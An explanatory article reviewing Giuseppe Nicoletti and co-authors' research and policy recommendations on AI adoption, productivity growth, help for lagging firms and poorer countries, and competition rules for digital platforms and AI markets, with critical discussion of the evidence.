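# Giuseppe Nicoletti's policy recommendations on AI diffusion, competition and market concentration

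## Who Giuseppe Nicoletti is and what problem his recommendations address

Giuseppe Nicoletti is an economist who studies why productivity, the output of an hour's work, grows faster in some countries and periods than in others, and what governments can do about it. He spent much of his career at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that compares the economies and policies of its mostly rich member countries. He has written several papers with various co-authors on digital technology and, since 2024, on artificial intelligence (AI). They repeatedly argue that a new technology adds little to growth while only a few leading firms use it well, so governments should help ordinary firms adopt it and keep markets open to newcomers.

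### Career and papers

Giuseppe Nicoletti is a senior fellow at LUISS University in Rome and a non-resident fellow at Bocconi University. According to his Bocconi profile, his main post at the OECD was head of the Economics Department's Structural Policy Analysis Division, from 2004 to 2021. He has continued to work for the OECD as a consultant, helping to extend its Product Market Regulation indicators, which score countries on how far their rules restrict competition, to digital markets. He holds a doctorate from New York University and once worked at the Italian Antitrust Authority, which may help explain why his papers on technology so often discuss competition law.

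Nicoletti's papers on this subject begin with business software. In *Going digital*, Andrews, Nicoletti and Timiliotis (2018) asked why firms in some European countries and industries adopted cloud computing and management software much faster than firms in others. Nicoletti, von Rueden and Andrews (2020) published a version of that work in the *European Economic Review* as *Digital technology diffusion*. Nicoletti's 2023 paper with Vitale and Abate dealt with competition in digital markets. In April 2024, he and four co-authors surveyed what economists knew about AI and what governments might do in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), which is the best single statement of his position on AI. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) then extended the subject to poorer countries in *AI and the Global Productivity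 Divide*.

His latest work studies intangible capital within firms, meaning lasting business assets without physical form, such as software, data, designs and ways of organising work. Cette, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, intangible assets and productivity*, linked high trust to productivity in industries that rely heavily on such assets. Bontadini, Jona-Lasinio and Nicoletti (2026), in *Organisational capital, ICT and productivity in the digital age*, studied organisational capital, the intangible capital in a firm's management practices and organisation. Their data end in 2019 and they deliberately excluded large language models, so the paper applies to today's AI only by analogy.

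None of these recommendations is OECD policy. The 2024 paper by Filippucci and colleagues came out of a joint project between the OECD and Italy's Department of the Treasury, and delegates from member governments commented on earlier versions. But it carries the usual disclaimer that such papers should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members. The 2018 conference paper has a similar notice. The two latest papers were published not by the OECD but by The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation with public funding. Nicoletti wrote all of these papers with other people, and an outsider cannot tell which recommendations were his own ideas, so it is safer to attribute them to Nicoletti and his co-authors.

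### The slowdown and the lagging firms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked (or per worker). In *Should AI stay or should AI go?*, a 2024 column for the economics site VoxEU, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues put labour productivity growth across OECD economies at about 2% a year between the 1970s and the 1990s and about 1% in the 2000s. Output per hour doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth, but takes about 70 at 1%. Filippucci and colleagues worry in particular about ageing societies, where fewer workers will have to support more retired people, and about paying for the green transition.

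Economists usually split labour productivity growth into two parts:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + growth in multifactor productivity

Here α is the weight of capital in production, often measured by capital's share of income. Multifactor productivity growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for additional labour and capital. Buying office staff second screens raises capital per hour worked, while multifactor productivity rises if the same staff, with the same screens, handle more cases by dividing the work better. Filippucci and colleagues attribute the long slowdown mainly to weaker multifactor productivity growth, rather than to firms no longer buying equipment.

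The slowdown is strange because it coincided with the spread of computers, broadband and cloud services, which ought to have helped. The economist Robert Solow had noted a similar puzzle in 1987, when he quipped that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Andrews and colleagues start from the modern version of this paradox and try to explain it by a failure of diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology from the firms or countries that first use it to the rest. Frontier firms, the most productive in their industry, kept improving, and their lead over lagging firms, those well behind them, grew.

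A hypothetical example shows why this would matter. Suppose all firms start at the same productivity level and frontier firms account for a tenth of the hours worked. If productivity grows by 5% a year at frontier firms and 0.5% at the rest, it grows by about 0.95% across the whole economy. Raising the frontier firms' growth by one percentage point, from 5% to 6%, would lift the total to 1.05%. Raising the other firms' growth by one point, from 0.5% to 1.5%, would lift it to 1.85%. Diffusion matters almost entirely because most of the economy is not at the frontier.

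It's less clear that diffusion explains most of the slowdown. Andrews and colleagues call it only one potential explanation, and the 2024 paper mentions others, including diminishing returns to research and the long drift of workers into services where productivity grows slowly. This matters for policy because helping lagging firms catch up raises growth only until they have caught up. After that, further growth has to come from the frontier. If research is yielding less and less, better diffusion would raise growth for some decades without fixing the underlying problem. AI appeals to economists with this worry partly because it might both help lagging firms catch up and speed up progress at the frontier.

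### AI as a production technology

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy ends up using and that sets off further inventions. Standard examples are the steam engine, electricity and computing, and Filippucci and colleagues count AI as the latest. Steam and electricity supplied energy and mainly changed physical work. Computers and the internet supplied calculation and communication and mainly changed routine mental work, while AI reaches a much broader range of mental tasks. Filippucci and colleagues also emphasise that AI is a "method of invention", a tool for finding new ideas as well as for producing existing goods more cheaply, but their comparison classes computers and the internet as one too. On their account, AI is new mainly because it can operate with less human involvement and improve through training and use, which earlier technologies could do little or not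 at all.

Nicoletti and his co-authors treat AI as a production technology with inputs and outputs. The intangible inputs are skills (engineers, programmers, data scientists), software (the model itself) and data. The tangible inputs are, above all, computing power, but also network connections and a lot of energy. AI uses these to produce content such as text and images, predictions and other analysis that support or replace human decisions, and, when combined with robots, physical work. The inputs are strong complements, so a firm with excellent data can do little with it without computing power.

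Any one of AI's inputs can become a bottleneck, and in 2024 several were concentrated among a few companies. A handful of companies dominated the market for AI computing power. Large platforms held data that nobody else could copy. In many American industries, ten employers accounted for around half of the job advertisements that asked for AI skills.

AI can raise productivity first of all through investment and innovation. Firms that build or buy AI systems increase their capital per hour worked, and if AI speeds up research, it also raises the productivity frontier year after year.

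Workers and capital also move to firms that use AI well, because those firms offer cheaper or better products than their less productive rivals, and this raises average productivity. Over a longer period, workers and capital can instead shift toward sectors where productivity grows more slowly, which lowers aggregate growth. Economists call this Baumol's disease, after William Baumol. In an example from Filippucci and colleagues, productivity grows by 3% a year in information technology and by 1% in personal services, and each sector employs half the workforce, so the economy grows by 2%. AI then automates much of information technology, demand for the sector's output fails to keep up, and its share of employment drops to 20%. After the initial boost has faded, aggregate growth is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%. Even if AI lifts productivity growth in information technology to 5%, aggregate growth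 is only 1.8%, still below the original 2%. Filippucci and colleagues note that recent data for Europe and the United States show very little influence of this kind over the past few decades, so the example is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

The last channel is spillovers, where knowledge leaks out of frontier firms and others imitate them. This is slow even when nobody obstructs it, because a firm seldom gets much from a general-purpose technology until its managers change how they organise staff, production and dealings with customers. National accounts miss much of the spending on these changes. Ownership of data can slow diffusion further. Corrado and colleagues estimate that investment in data may have raised the contribution of intangible capital to productivity growth by up to a quarter of a percentage point. They also estimate that proprietary data weakened the spread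 of innovations, since rivals cannot replicate them, and that so far this loss may have more than cancelled the gain. If this is roughly right, competition and diffusion are hard to treat separately.

### Three conditions and an order of priorities

Filippucci and colleagues argued in April 2024 that whether AI delivers on any of this depends on three conditions, which they judged "far from being met". First, developers have to compete, and the technology has to spread widely among its users. Second, AI has to complement people more than it replaces them, which takes suitable skills and new tasks for humans. Third, people have to be able to trust AI systems, or a backlash may hold back even the useful ones.

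The evidence behind that verdict is uneven. It is solid on the first condition, since AI inputs were concentrated and fewer than 5% of American firms then reported using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Filippucci and colleagues cite in their column. The adoption figure is also the one most likely to be out of date, and the paper's cross-country figures were already old because they ended in 2021 and so largely missed generative AI. On the second condition, Filippucci and colleagues write that the balance between helping and replacing workers is still uncertain, which doesn't mean the condition has failed. Their summary of the evidence doesn't cover trust. They later cite an OECD survey in which 42% of adults expected AI mainly to benefit people over the next two decades and 35% expected it mainly to harm them, but that doesn't show a collapse of confidence. The paper supports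 only the claim that AI development was concentrated and its use still narrow.

Nicoletti and his co-authors put market competition and broad access to AI first, as the most urgent priorities, provided governments preserve incentives to innovate. Training, education and redistribution come next, to address worker displacement and rising inequality. This order largely reflects timing. High fixed costs and the advantages of an early lead can leave a few firms with most of a market (market concentration) and make it harder for new firms to enter and challenge them (weaker contestability). The authors already saw this risk in AI markets. They expected effects on jobs to take longer, but wanted governments to act early on those too.

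The order of priorities after the first is rather loose. The summary of the 2024 paper lists bias, misinformation and privacy after training and redistribution. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues move reliability and bias up among the immediate priorities in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the OECD's economics blog from the same month. They also do not estimate how much growth each policy would bring. A reader who thinks mass displacement of workers is close could accept their whole framework and still reverse the ranking.

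The proviso about innovation also raises a difficulty, because companies invest heavily in AI partly in the hope of large profits that stronger competition would take away. Filippucci and colleagues rely on earlier work by Aghion and co-authors, who found that competition and intellectual property protection drive innovation together. This position is reasonable but leaves open how much protection is enough, and Filippucci and colleagues describe the research on copyright and AI training as scant.

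Andrews and colleagues had already linked adoption with competition before 2024. They sorted the obstacles to adopting digital technology into weak capabilities, such as poor management and missing skills, and weak incentives, such as markets where lagging firms survive easily. They found that each kind of improvement did more good when combined with the other. The AI paper applies much the same thinking to a technology whose suppliers are far more concentrated.

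The policy chapter of the 2024 paper mixes Filippucci and colleagues' own advice with ideas they report from others. Sastry and co-authors proposed governing AI through control of computing power, and Acemoglu, Johnson and others proposed steering research towards tools that assist workers. Filippucci and colleagues themselves want authorities to enforce competition law against harmful mergers and abuses of market power, and governments to promote access to training data and make it easier for different AI systems to work together. They also want workers to have skills that complement AI.

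## Getting digital tools and AI into lagging firms and poorer countries

Nicoletti and his co-authors' most direct evidence on what helps ordinary firms adopt technology comes from business software of the 2010s. How well it applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles that software.

### What made firms adopt earlier software

Andrews and colleagues used a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten employees, in 25 industries and 25 European countries (including Turkey), and averaged the answers over 2010-16. They looked at cloud computing, which means renting storage and computing power over the internet, and two kinds of management software. Customer relationship management software keeps track of customers. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's orders, stock, staff and accounts into one shared database. These tools were familiar by 2016, but only 18% of Polish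 firms used cloud computing, compared with 60% of Finnish firms.

They put such differences down to firms' capabilities and incentives. Capabilities include good managers, skilled staff and people in jobs that suit them. Incentives come from new rivals, rules that let a firm hire and fire when the work changes, and investors willing to fund risky projects. A firm with able managers may not bother with new software if no rival threatens it, and a firm under heavy pressure may buy software that nobody there can run.

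The hard part is to separate policy from everything else that distinguishes Denmark from Greece. Andrews and colleagues borrowed a method from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, which compares industries within each country. Good management should matter more in industries that employ many graduates. If it really helps adoption, the gap between those industries and the rest should be wider in well-managed countries. Their equation is:

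adoption in industry s of country c = β₁ × fast broadband + β₂ × (policy in c × exposure of s) + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect accounts for anything that raises adoption equally in, for example, all Danish industries, and the industry effect accounts for anything that makes, for example, telecoms firms adopt more in every country. Exposure is how strongly an industry should react to the policy. It is calculated from American data so that European policies could not have influenced it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of firms in graduate-heavy industries and 30% of other firms use the cloud in a well-managed country, compared with 25% and 15% in a badly managed one. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, and the 10-point difference between them is attributed to management.

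These are the main estimates, all for a move from one country's level to another's:

| Factor | Change | Industries that should gain more | Extra adoption there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management practices | Greece to Denmark | Knowledge-intensive | About 10 points (cloud) |
| Computer training for low-skilled staff | Greece to Denmark | Knowledge-intensive | About 7 points (cloud, customer software) |
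| Venture capital | Czech Republic to Denmark | Dependent on outside finance | About 8 points (advanced cloud) |
| Paperwork for start-ups | Turkey to Netherlands | High turnover of firms | 3-4 points (cloud) |
| Hiring and firing rules | Portugal to United Kingdom | High turnover of firms | 3-5 points (most tools) |

The table has no row for broadband because the study gives no usable estimate of its effect. Fast connections were associated with higher adoption of every tool, but firms also buy fast connections because they already use the cloud, so Andrews and colleagues do not infer a causal effect.

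The last column compares knowledge-intensive industries with other industries, so the ten points for Greece are not the rise in cloud adoption across the whole country if Greek managers worked like Danish ones. The country effect absorbs any gain that all industries share, so the true national effect could be larger. It could also be close to zero, if knowledge-intensive industries gained by drawing good staff away from the others. The assumed changes are also very large. In Greece, the share of workers under modern management practices would have to rise from 8% to 40%. In the more cautious estimates, that change yields about 8 points rather than 10.

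Andrews and colleagues present their estimates on the assumption that the relationships are causal, but each estimate alone is weak evidence of cause and effect. Their method rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that some countries adopt more of everything. It can't rule out the influence of another national trait that also matters most in knowledge-intensive industries. Countries with good managers tend to have good training and online public services too, and the study uses the same measure of exposure for all three. The estimate for management may therefore include some of the effect of training, and adding the estimates together would count some of the same effect twice. Causation could also run the other way, since firms that buy software then train people to use it. The study can't check which came first because it has only one average for each industry and country. It is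 decent evidence that management, skills and open markets matter together, but it doesn't reliably show how much each one matters.

Andrews and colleagues also estimated that better management increased cloud adoption about three times as much where start-ups faced little paperwork as where they faced a lot, and about twice as much where hiring and firing rules were looser. Cutting paperwork is also cheaper and quicker than improving a country's managers, so it is an attractive first step even though its own estimated effect is small.

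Neither management quality nor training had a detectable link with ERP adoption. Firms generally adopt ERP only once they reach a certain size, and installing it is slow and expensive. But of the tools in the study, ERP requires the most reorganisation within a firm, so it may be the most similar to serious use of AI. If so, the policies that seemed to help with cloud computing could do less for AI.

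### Who gained from the software

In 2019 Gal, Nicoletti and co-authors combined data on individual European firms' productivity with data on digital adoption in each industry. Firms did better in industries where adoption was higher, especially in manufacturing and in routine work. But the firms that were already more productive gained most, and gains were smaller where skills were scarce. This weakens the hope that diffusion will close the gap between frontier and lagging firms, because the gap grows if every firm gets the same software and the best firms get more out of it.

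Nicoletti and several colleagues stressed skills again in the OECD's *Spurring growth and closing gaps through digitalization in a post-COVID world* (2021), a paper for the G20 group of large economies. They cite an estimate by Sorbe and co-authors that if the average OECD country closed half its skills gap with the best performers, digital adoption would rise by 6-8% and firms' productivity growth by 3.5 percentage points after three years. The 3.5-point figure is presumably a total over the three years, since annual productivity growth in most rich economies was then around 1% or lower.

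Organisational capital is a plausible candidate for what the better firms have and the others lack. Bontadini and colleagues measured its contribution in 39 industries in eight EU countries, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1995 to 2019. For the bought-in kind, they count part of an industry's spending on outside services such as management consulting. For the in-house kind, they count part of managers' pay, on the assumption that managers spend some of their time building lasting ways of working. With all capital measured per hour worked, their model is:

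growth in output per hour = α₁ × growth in physical capital + α₂ × growth in other intangibles + α₃ × growth in in-house organisational capital + α₄ × growth in bought-in organisational capital + controls

Firms may invest more because they are already doing well, so Bontadini and colleagues use past investment to predict current investment and estimate the effects from the predicted part. Across all industries, 1% more in-house capital goes with about 0.54% more output per hour, and 1% more bought-in capital with about 0.24% more. In highly digital industries the figures are 0.43% and 0.08%. The in-house effect there is about five times the bought-in effect, but only because the bought-in figure is so much lower than it is across all industries. The effect of in-house capital, but not of bought-in capital, was also larger in industries with more computers and software.

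Several things might explain this. Much of what makes a firm run well is unwritten and specific to that firm, such as knowing which supplier will deliver early or which approval step is safe to skip. Consultants can sell general methods but not this knowledge. A firm also needs people who understand its processes before it can judge and use outside advice. And the firm may lose access to that advice when a consulting contract ends, whereas managers who redesigned a process themselves can redesign it again.

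Another explanation, which Bontadini and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that firms hire consultants in response to current business conditions, which makes the effect of consulting harder to isolate. The sizes of the estimates also call for caution. The estimated effects of all kinds of capital add up to well over 1, which would mean that doubling capital per hour more than doubles output per hour. The comparison between in-house and bought-in capital is more believable than either estimate, but it compares percentage changes in two different stocks, so it doesn't show that a euro spent on managers' time earns more than a euro spent on consultants.

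### Why AI is easy to try and hard to use well

Filippucci and colleagues argue that "plug and play" uses of technologies like AI are rare, even though AI looks far easier to adopt than ERP. Anyone can open a chatbot and type, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot might save a few minutes on each letter. But to have AI settle routine claims, the insurer needs clean records, rules for when a person steps in, someone who answers for mistakes, and other work for the staff. Managers have to find out by trial and error what works, and they have to invest well before they see the gains.

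Large firms lead mainly because most of these costs are fixed. Redesigning how an insurer handles claims costs about the same whether it receives a thousand claims or a million. A large firm also tends to have more data and specialists, and it can survive a failed experiment. Filippucci and colleagues cite evidence that young firms and old, established ones used AI more than those in between, and that use was higher among frontier firms.

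Specialist AI skills are even more concentrated than AI use. Only about 0.34% of workers in OECD countries had AI skills in 2019. In American retail in 2022, fewer than 1% of job advertisements listed them, and ten employers, including Amazon, posted almost all of those. Filippucci and colleagues worry that this will widen the gap between firms. Their worry is well founded for firms that want to build their own systems, but less so for a shop or an accountant's office that buys a finished product, because job advertisements for data scientists are weak evidence of whether ordinary staff can use such a product.

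The adoption figures in the 2024 paper are now out of date. The literature overview *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, then under 5%, had reached 18% in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in wording, since the older question covered AI in producing goods and services and the newer one covers any business function. Earlier American data showed more use in large firms and in young ones, though use did not rise steadily with size. In the EU, according to Eurostat, about 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, including about 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones. OECD figures for the same year are similar, at about 20% overall, 17% for small firms and 52% for large ones.

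AI is spreading quickly, mostly without help from governments. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) studied records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, up to March 2026. Use grew fast, both because new firms signed up and because existing customers used it more. Within firms it reached many kinds of job, and early-career staff used it especially heavily. On this evidence, a government that subsidised chatbot subscriptions would mostly pay for what firms would have bought anyway.

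In the American survey, 57% of adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit it into their work. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses companies' annual filings to the American securities regulator, where false statements are illegal. In 2025, 11% of these large companies had built AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% used it to produce goods or services. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the deep adoption. Profitability dipped before it rose (a J-curve), and productivity did not differ between adopters and non-adopters.

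This supports Filippucci and colleagues' diagnosis but weakens the case for some of their remedies. The largest American companies already have fast broadband, skilled staff and plenty of money. If most of them have not reorganised around AI, broadband, training and finance are not enough, and a ministry could probably teach them little. The case for public help is stronger for small firms, which often lack the managers and specialists to attempt the change.

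### What they recommend for firms, and whether it works

Filippucci and colleagues want governments to redesign education and training to build the skills that complement AI, and to consider more public money for retraining. They also favour spending on digital infrastructure. In the 2021 OECD paper for the G20, Nicoletti and his colleagues gave more detail, recommending financial incentives for adult learning, incentives for private broadband investment in neglected areas, and public investment where no private firm would build. They also want deeper equity markets and targeted public support for intangible investment, because a small firm can borrow against a building far more easily than against a training programme. The 2024 paper also mentions public finance for AI developers, an idea from France's AI commission.

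Bontadini and colleagues argue that tax breaks for computers and software will disappoint unless governments also help firms, especially small ones, improve their management and organisation. They admit that it is hard to decide which firms to help and how, and that there is little experience to learn from. They cite encouraging studies of American management training for Italian firms after the Second World War and of recent programmes in India, Mexico and Italy.

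Their examples seem inconsistent with their main finding. The Mexican trial offered small firms subsidised consulting, and the Indian one sent consultants into textile plants. Both provided outside advice, though the firms did not pay its full cost. The examples could still fit the finding if managers kept up the habits they had learned after the consultants left. In that case, advice helps when it changes how the firm works, whether or not the adviser is an employee. A government could pay for long, hands-on programmes and check a year later whether firms still used the new practices.

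Ordinary training has a more mixed record. In 2018, Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed about 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed and found average effects on employment near zero in the first year, with better results after two or three years. Many trials of short business courses in poorer countries found no clear effect, often because they were too small to detect a modest one. When the economist David McKenzie pooled such trials in 2021, he found average gains of about 5% in sales and 10% in profits. Gains of that size can justify a cheap course but would not turn a lagging firm into a frontier one, and none of these results concerns AI. Andrews and colleagues found that training low-skilled staff was associated with nearly twice as much extra adoption as training high-skilled staff. This is a useful hint about whom to train, but it comes from the same cross-section as their other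 estimates.

Filippucci and colleagues also suggest that governments ban, limit or examine more closely the non-compete clauses that stop employees from joining a rival or starting one. Such clauses could keep scarce AI specialists inside the few firms that already have them. Proposals range from a complete ban to shorter terms or compulsory compensation for the worker. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a near-total ban in April 2024, the month the paper came out. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission lacked the authority to issue it. In September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal and turned to action against individual employers. American workers therefore still depend on state law. California, home to many leading AI companies, has long refused to enforce most of these clauses, which makes a national ban less important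 for AI, though the clauses still matter elsewhere.

### Poorer countries

Chaar and colleagues apply the argument about capabilities to countries. They expect low-income and lower-middle-income countries to gain less from AI than rich ones, partly because fewer of their jobs are suited to it, but mainly because fewer people and firms will be able to use it. By May 2025, ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries was about a tenth of that in high-income countries.

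The most basic barrier is poor infrastructure. Only 47% of people in low-income countries have electricity, against 91% in lower-middle-income countries, and 4G mobile networks reach 17% of the rural population in low-income countries. Education is the next barrier. Almost no chatbot users lack formal schooling, but 59% of people in low-income countries and 32% in lower-middle-income countries do. Language is also a barrier. In mid-2025, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude models fell by 21-54% when they answered in Yoruba, a major West African language.

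Cost is another barrier. A year of ChatGPT Plus, at about $20 a month, costs around 25% of average annual income in low-income countries and 10% in lower-middle-income ones. Firms there are also smaller and find it harder to borrow, so the fixed costs of reorganising are harder for them to cover.

Chaar and colleagues also consider two possible advantages for poorer countries. The first is that about three-quarters of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and younger people take up AI faster. But they roughly estimate that this would raise adoption by only 5-10% compared with an older workforce. The second is that poorer countries might skip older technologies. Their firms did this with mobile phones, which they adopted widely without ever having had many landlines, but not with advanced automation, which needs computers, internet access and a reorganised workplace. Chaar and colleagues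 think AI is more like automation.

They therefore advise governments to work first on energy and digital infrastructure, then on skills, then on access to finance, and finally on regulation and other institutions. They also want poorer countries to have access to the best foreign models, since building their own would cost too much. The order is sensible, but it is based on a largely qualitative review, not a comparison of what the same amount of money would achieve in each area.

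Some barriers look lower than these figures suggest. The data on who uses chatbots end in March 2024 and describe early users, who are nearly always better educated than later ones. Voice could help people who cannot read, though Chaar and colleagues note that it needs more computing power and a better connection. ChatGPT has a free version, and in August 2025 OpenAI began selling a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Chaar and colleagues report that running a demanding set of test questions cost over €900 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and as little as €20 with cheaper models, which scored 52%, compared with 69% for GPT-5. The cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks. Some tools also need hardly any infrastructure. A banana disease app in Colombia works mostly offline, and X-ray machines with AI run on batteries in South Sudan and Tajikistan.

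Falling prices don't help people without electricity, so the case for putting infrastructure first is strong in low-income countries. Power and schools would be worth building there even if AI turned out to be useless. The case is much weaker in lower-middle-income countries, where nine in ten people have electricity and 4G reaches 87% of the rural population. A shortage of skills and of firms with suitable work is more likely to be the constraint there. India and the Philippines, both in this group, used AI more in 2024 relative to the size of their economies than the rich countries in the comparison. Chaar and colleagues think this is probably because both have large industries that export computer and business services to richer countries.

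## Keeping digital and AI markets open to competition

Competition among the firms that use a technology helps it spread, because firms with strong rivals adopt more technology. *Competition, Regulation and Growth in a Digitized World* (Nicoletti, Vitale and Abate, 2023) examines what happens when the suppliers of digital services face few rivals. It covers search engines, app stores, marketplaces and social networks, and the 2024 AI paper builds on its analysis.

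### How a gatekeeper keeps its position

A gatekeeper is a platform so large that other businesses must go through it to reach their customers. Its advantage starts with data. Many firms can use the same records without using them up, but the firm that collects them can exclude others. A newcomer can seldom buy a substitute because buyers can't judge data before using them, sellers can't easily stop buyers from passing them on, and privacy law restricts many sales. A new search engine therefore starts without any record of what people search for and click on.

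The advantage then grows with use. More queries improve a search engine's results, and better results attract more queries. Marketplaces and social networks also have network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Once most customers rely on a single platform, sellers have no other way to reach them. The market may then "tip", with one company taking nearly all of it. Even a rival with a better product may then fail for lack of users and data.

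Nicoletti and colleagues describe how a gatekeeper can extend this power into related markets. For example, the owner of a dominant marketplace can see from its records that a certain kettle sells well, launch its own kettle, and rank it above the original (self-preferencing). The new sales then give it more data. Similarly, Spotify competes with Apple Music but depends on Apple's app store to reach iPhone users. Nicoletti and colleagues cite a European study in which about half of the businesses that sell through platforms reported unfair trading practices. It estimated the cost at €2 billion to €19.5 billion a year, a range too wide to give much idea of the size of the problem.

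A gatekeeper can also buy a promising start-up and shut down its project, which economists call a "killer acquisition". The term comes from a study of drug companies by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, who estimated that 5-7% of acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Technology companies often keep the product they buy, as Facebook did with Instagram, so the drug figure may not apply to them. But merger rules can miss purchases of start-ups, which often have hardly any turnover. In an OECD survey, 52 of 55 jurisdictions used turnover to decide which mergers to examine. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014 fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the European Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked it to. Germany and Austria have since added thresholds based on the purchase price.

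None of this makes a dominant position permanent. TikTok became a major rival to Meta's Facebook and Instagram despite their existing users and data. In November 2025 an American judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some economists doubt that data are an insurmountable barrier.

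### What proprietary data do to growth

In *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity*, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the loss to the whole economy from private control of data. They measured investment in data in nine European countries and concluded that about half of all intangible capital is essentially data. They estimate a gain in labour productivity growth of 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points a year, which arises because firms get better designs, forecasts and marketing for the same money.

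The larger loss comes from weaker imitation. A manufacturer can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, but it can't do that with a forecasting system trained on ten years of the rival's orders. Corrado and colleagues put this loss at about 0.3 points a year of multifactor productivity growth in Europe between 2010 and 2019, and 0.4 points in the United States, which leaves a net loss of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points.

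The loss from missing imitation is less certain than the gain because it was modelled rather than observed. The study is also not independent support for Nicoletti's position, since Cecilia Jona-Lasinio co-wrote both it and the 2024 AI paper. Corrado and colleagues also report evidence against a general rise in market power. When they count all intangible capital, American private industry as a whole does not seem to have earned abnormal profits. A few digital markets could still be exceptions.

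Data sharing could bring sizeable gains. *The value of data in digital-based business models* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2022) finds in a simulation that even limited diffusion of data capital could raise labour productivity growth by up to half a percentage point a year, though the effect depends heavily on policy.

### Rules in advance

Competition authorities mostly work ex post, punishing a firm after it has done harm. Nicoletti and colleagues think this is too slow and too narrow for digital markets. The law generally forbids abusing a dominant position, but not holding one. A platform that won its users with a better product may lawfully refuse to share its data, even if the refusal keeps every newcomer out. When a firm breaks the law, investigators look at one or a few practices, and the firm's lead keeps growing in the meantime. In 2010, for example, the European Commission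 began investigating how Google ranked its own shopping service. It fined Google in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024.

Nicoletti and colleagues therefore favour adding ex-ante rules, which bind the largest platforms before anyone has proved harm. They compared a law in the EU with proposals in the United Kingdom and the United States:

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
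|---|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Firms check themselves against set criteria and notify the Commission | The regulator designates them | The regulator designates them |
| Duties | One fixed list for all | A code tailored to each firm | Broad prohibitions, enforced through the courts |
| Possible defence | None based on efficiency | The conduct brings efficiencies or other benefits | The conduct does not harm competition, or privacy rules require it |
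| Data | Users can move their data in real time; rival search engines get search data on fair terms | The regulator can order access to data, or limit sharing within the firm | Business users can get the data they generate; the platform can't use them for its own products |
| Outcome | In force since November 2022 | In force since January 2025 | Never passed |

A fixed list of rules is predictable and quick to apply, but it places much the same requirements on app stores and social networks. Tailored codes can suit each business, but they take longer to write and leave firms unsure what the law will require. Nicoletti and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't say which approach they prefer.

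The EU acted first, and its Digital Markets Act has applied in full to the first six gatekeepers since March 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made its first designations in October 2025, covering Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The main American bill, on self-preferencing, lapsed when Congress's term ended in January 2023, and a second version lapsed two years later.

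American authorities therefore had to rely on the courts. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, and Google appealed. EU law had imposed a similar duty 18 months earlier without a trial, which supports the claim that enforcement after the fact is slow. But the judge also took into account the competition that search had begun to face from AI chatbots during the case, which a fixed rule written in 2020 could not have allowed for.

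Nicoletti and colleagues concede that such rules have drawbacks. Sharing data can invade privacy, while privacy rules make data harder to reuse and may slow innovation. A duty to let users move their data can burden a new platform more than an established one. Breaking up a firm or restricting its conduct can reduce efficiency, quality or variety for consumers. Some evidence supports these worries. Janssen and co-authors found that the number of new apps in Google's store fell by about half after the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018.

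Other economists object that rules set in advance deter investment. David Teece and Henry Kahwaty argued in 2021 that the Commission had underestimated how much innovation would be lost under the Digital Markets Act, including innovation by platforms that enter each other's markets. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 European telecoms operators and found that rules giving rivals access to a network reduced investment by both established firms and entrants. This finding poses a problem for Nicoletti and colleagues, who call the opening of telecoms markets a useful comparison for digital regulation.

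The objection is much stronger for an AI model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train than for data that a platform collects anyway. A developer forced to share its model might not build the next one, whereas Google would still record searches if it had to share some of them, because it needs them to run its own service. Rules can also delay new products. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them there in spring 2025, several months after the American launch. Only Apple knows how much the law contributed to the delay, but the delay slowed diffusion whatever the reason.

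### Market power in AI

Filippucci and colleagues expected AI to be even more prone to concentration than earlier digital services. AI models tend to improve as developers add computing power and data, which favours whoever can spend the most. They can also improve through use, as search engines do. A company with both a leading model and a large shop or search engine could use the model to steer customers to its own products. Weak competition would slow diffusion because developers would have less reason to improve their models and ordinary firms would pay more for them.

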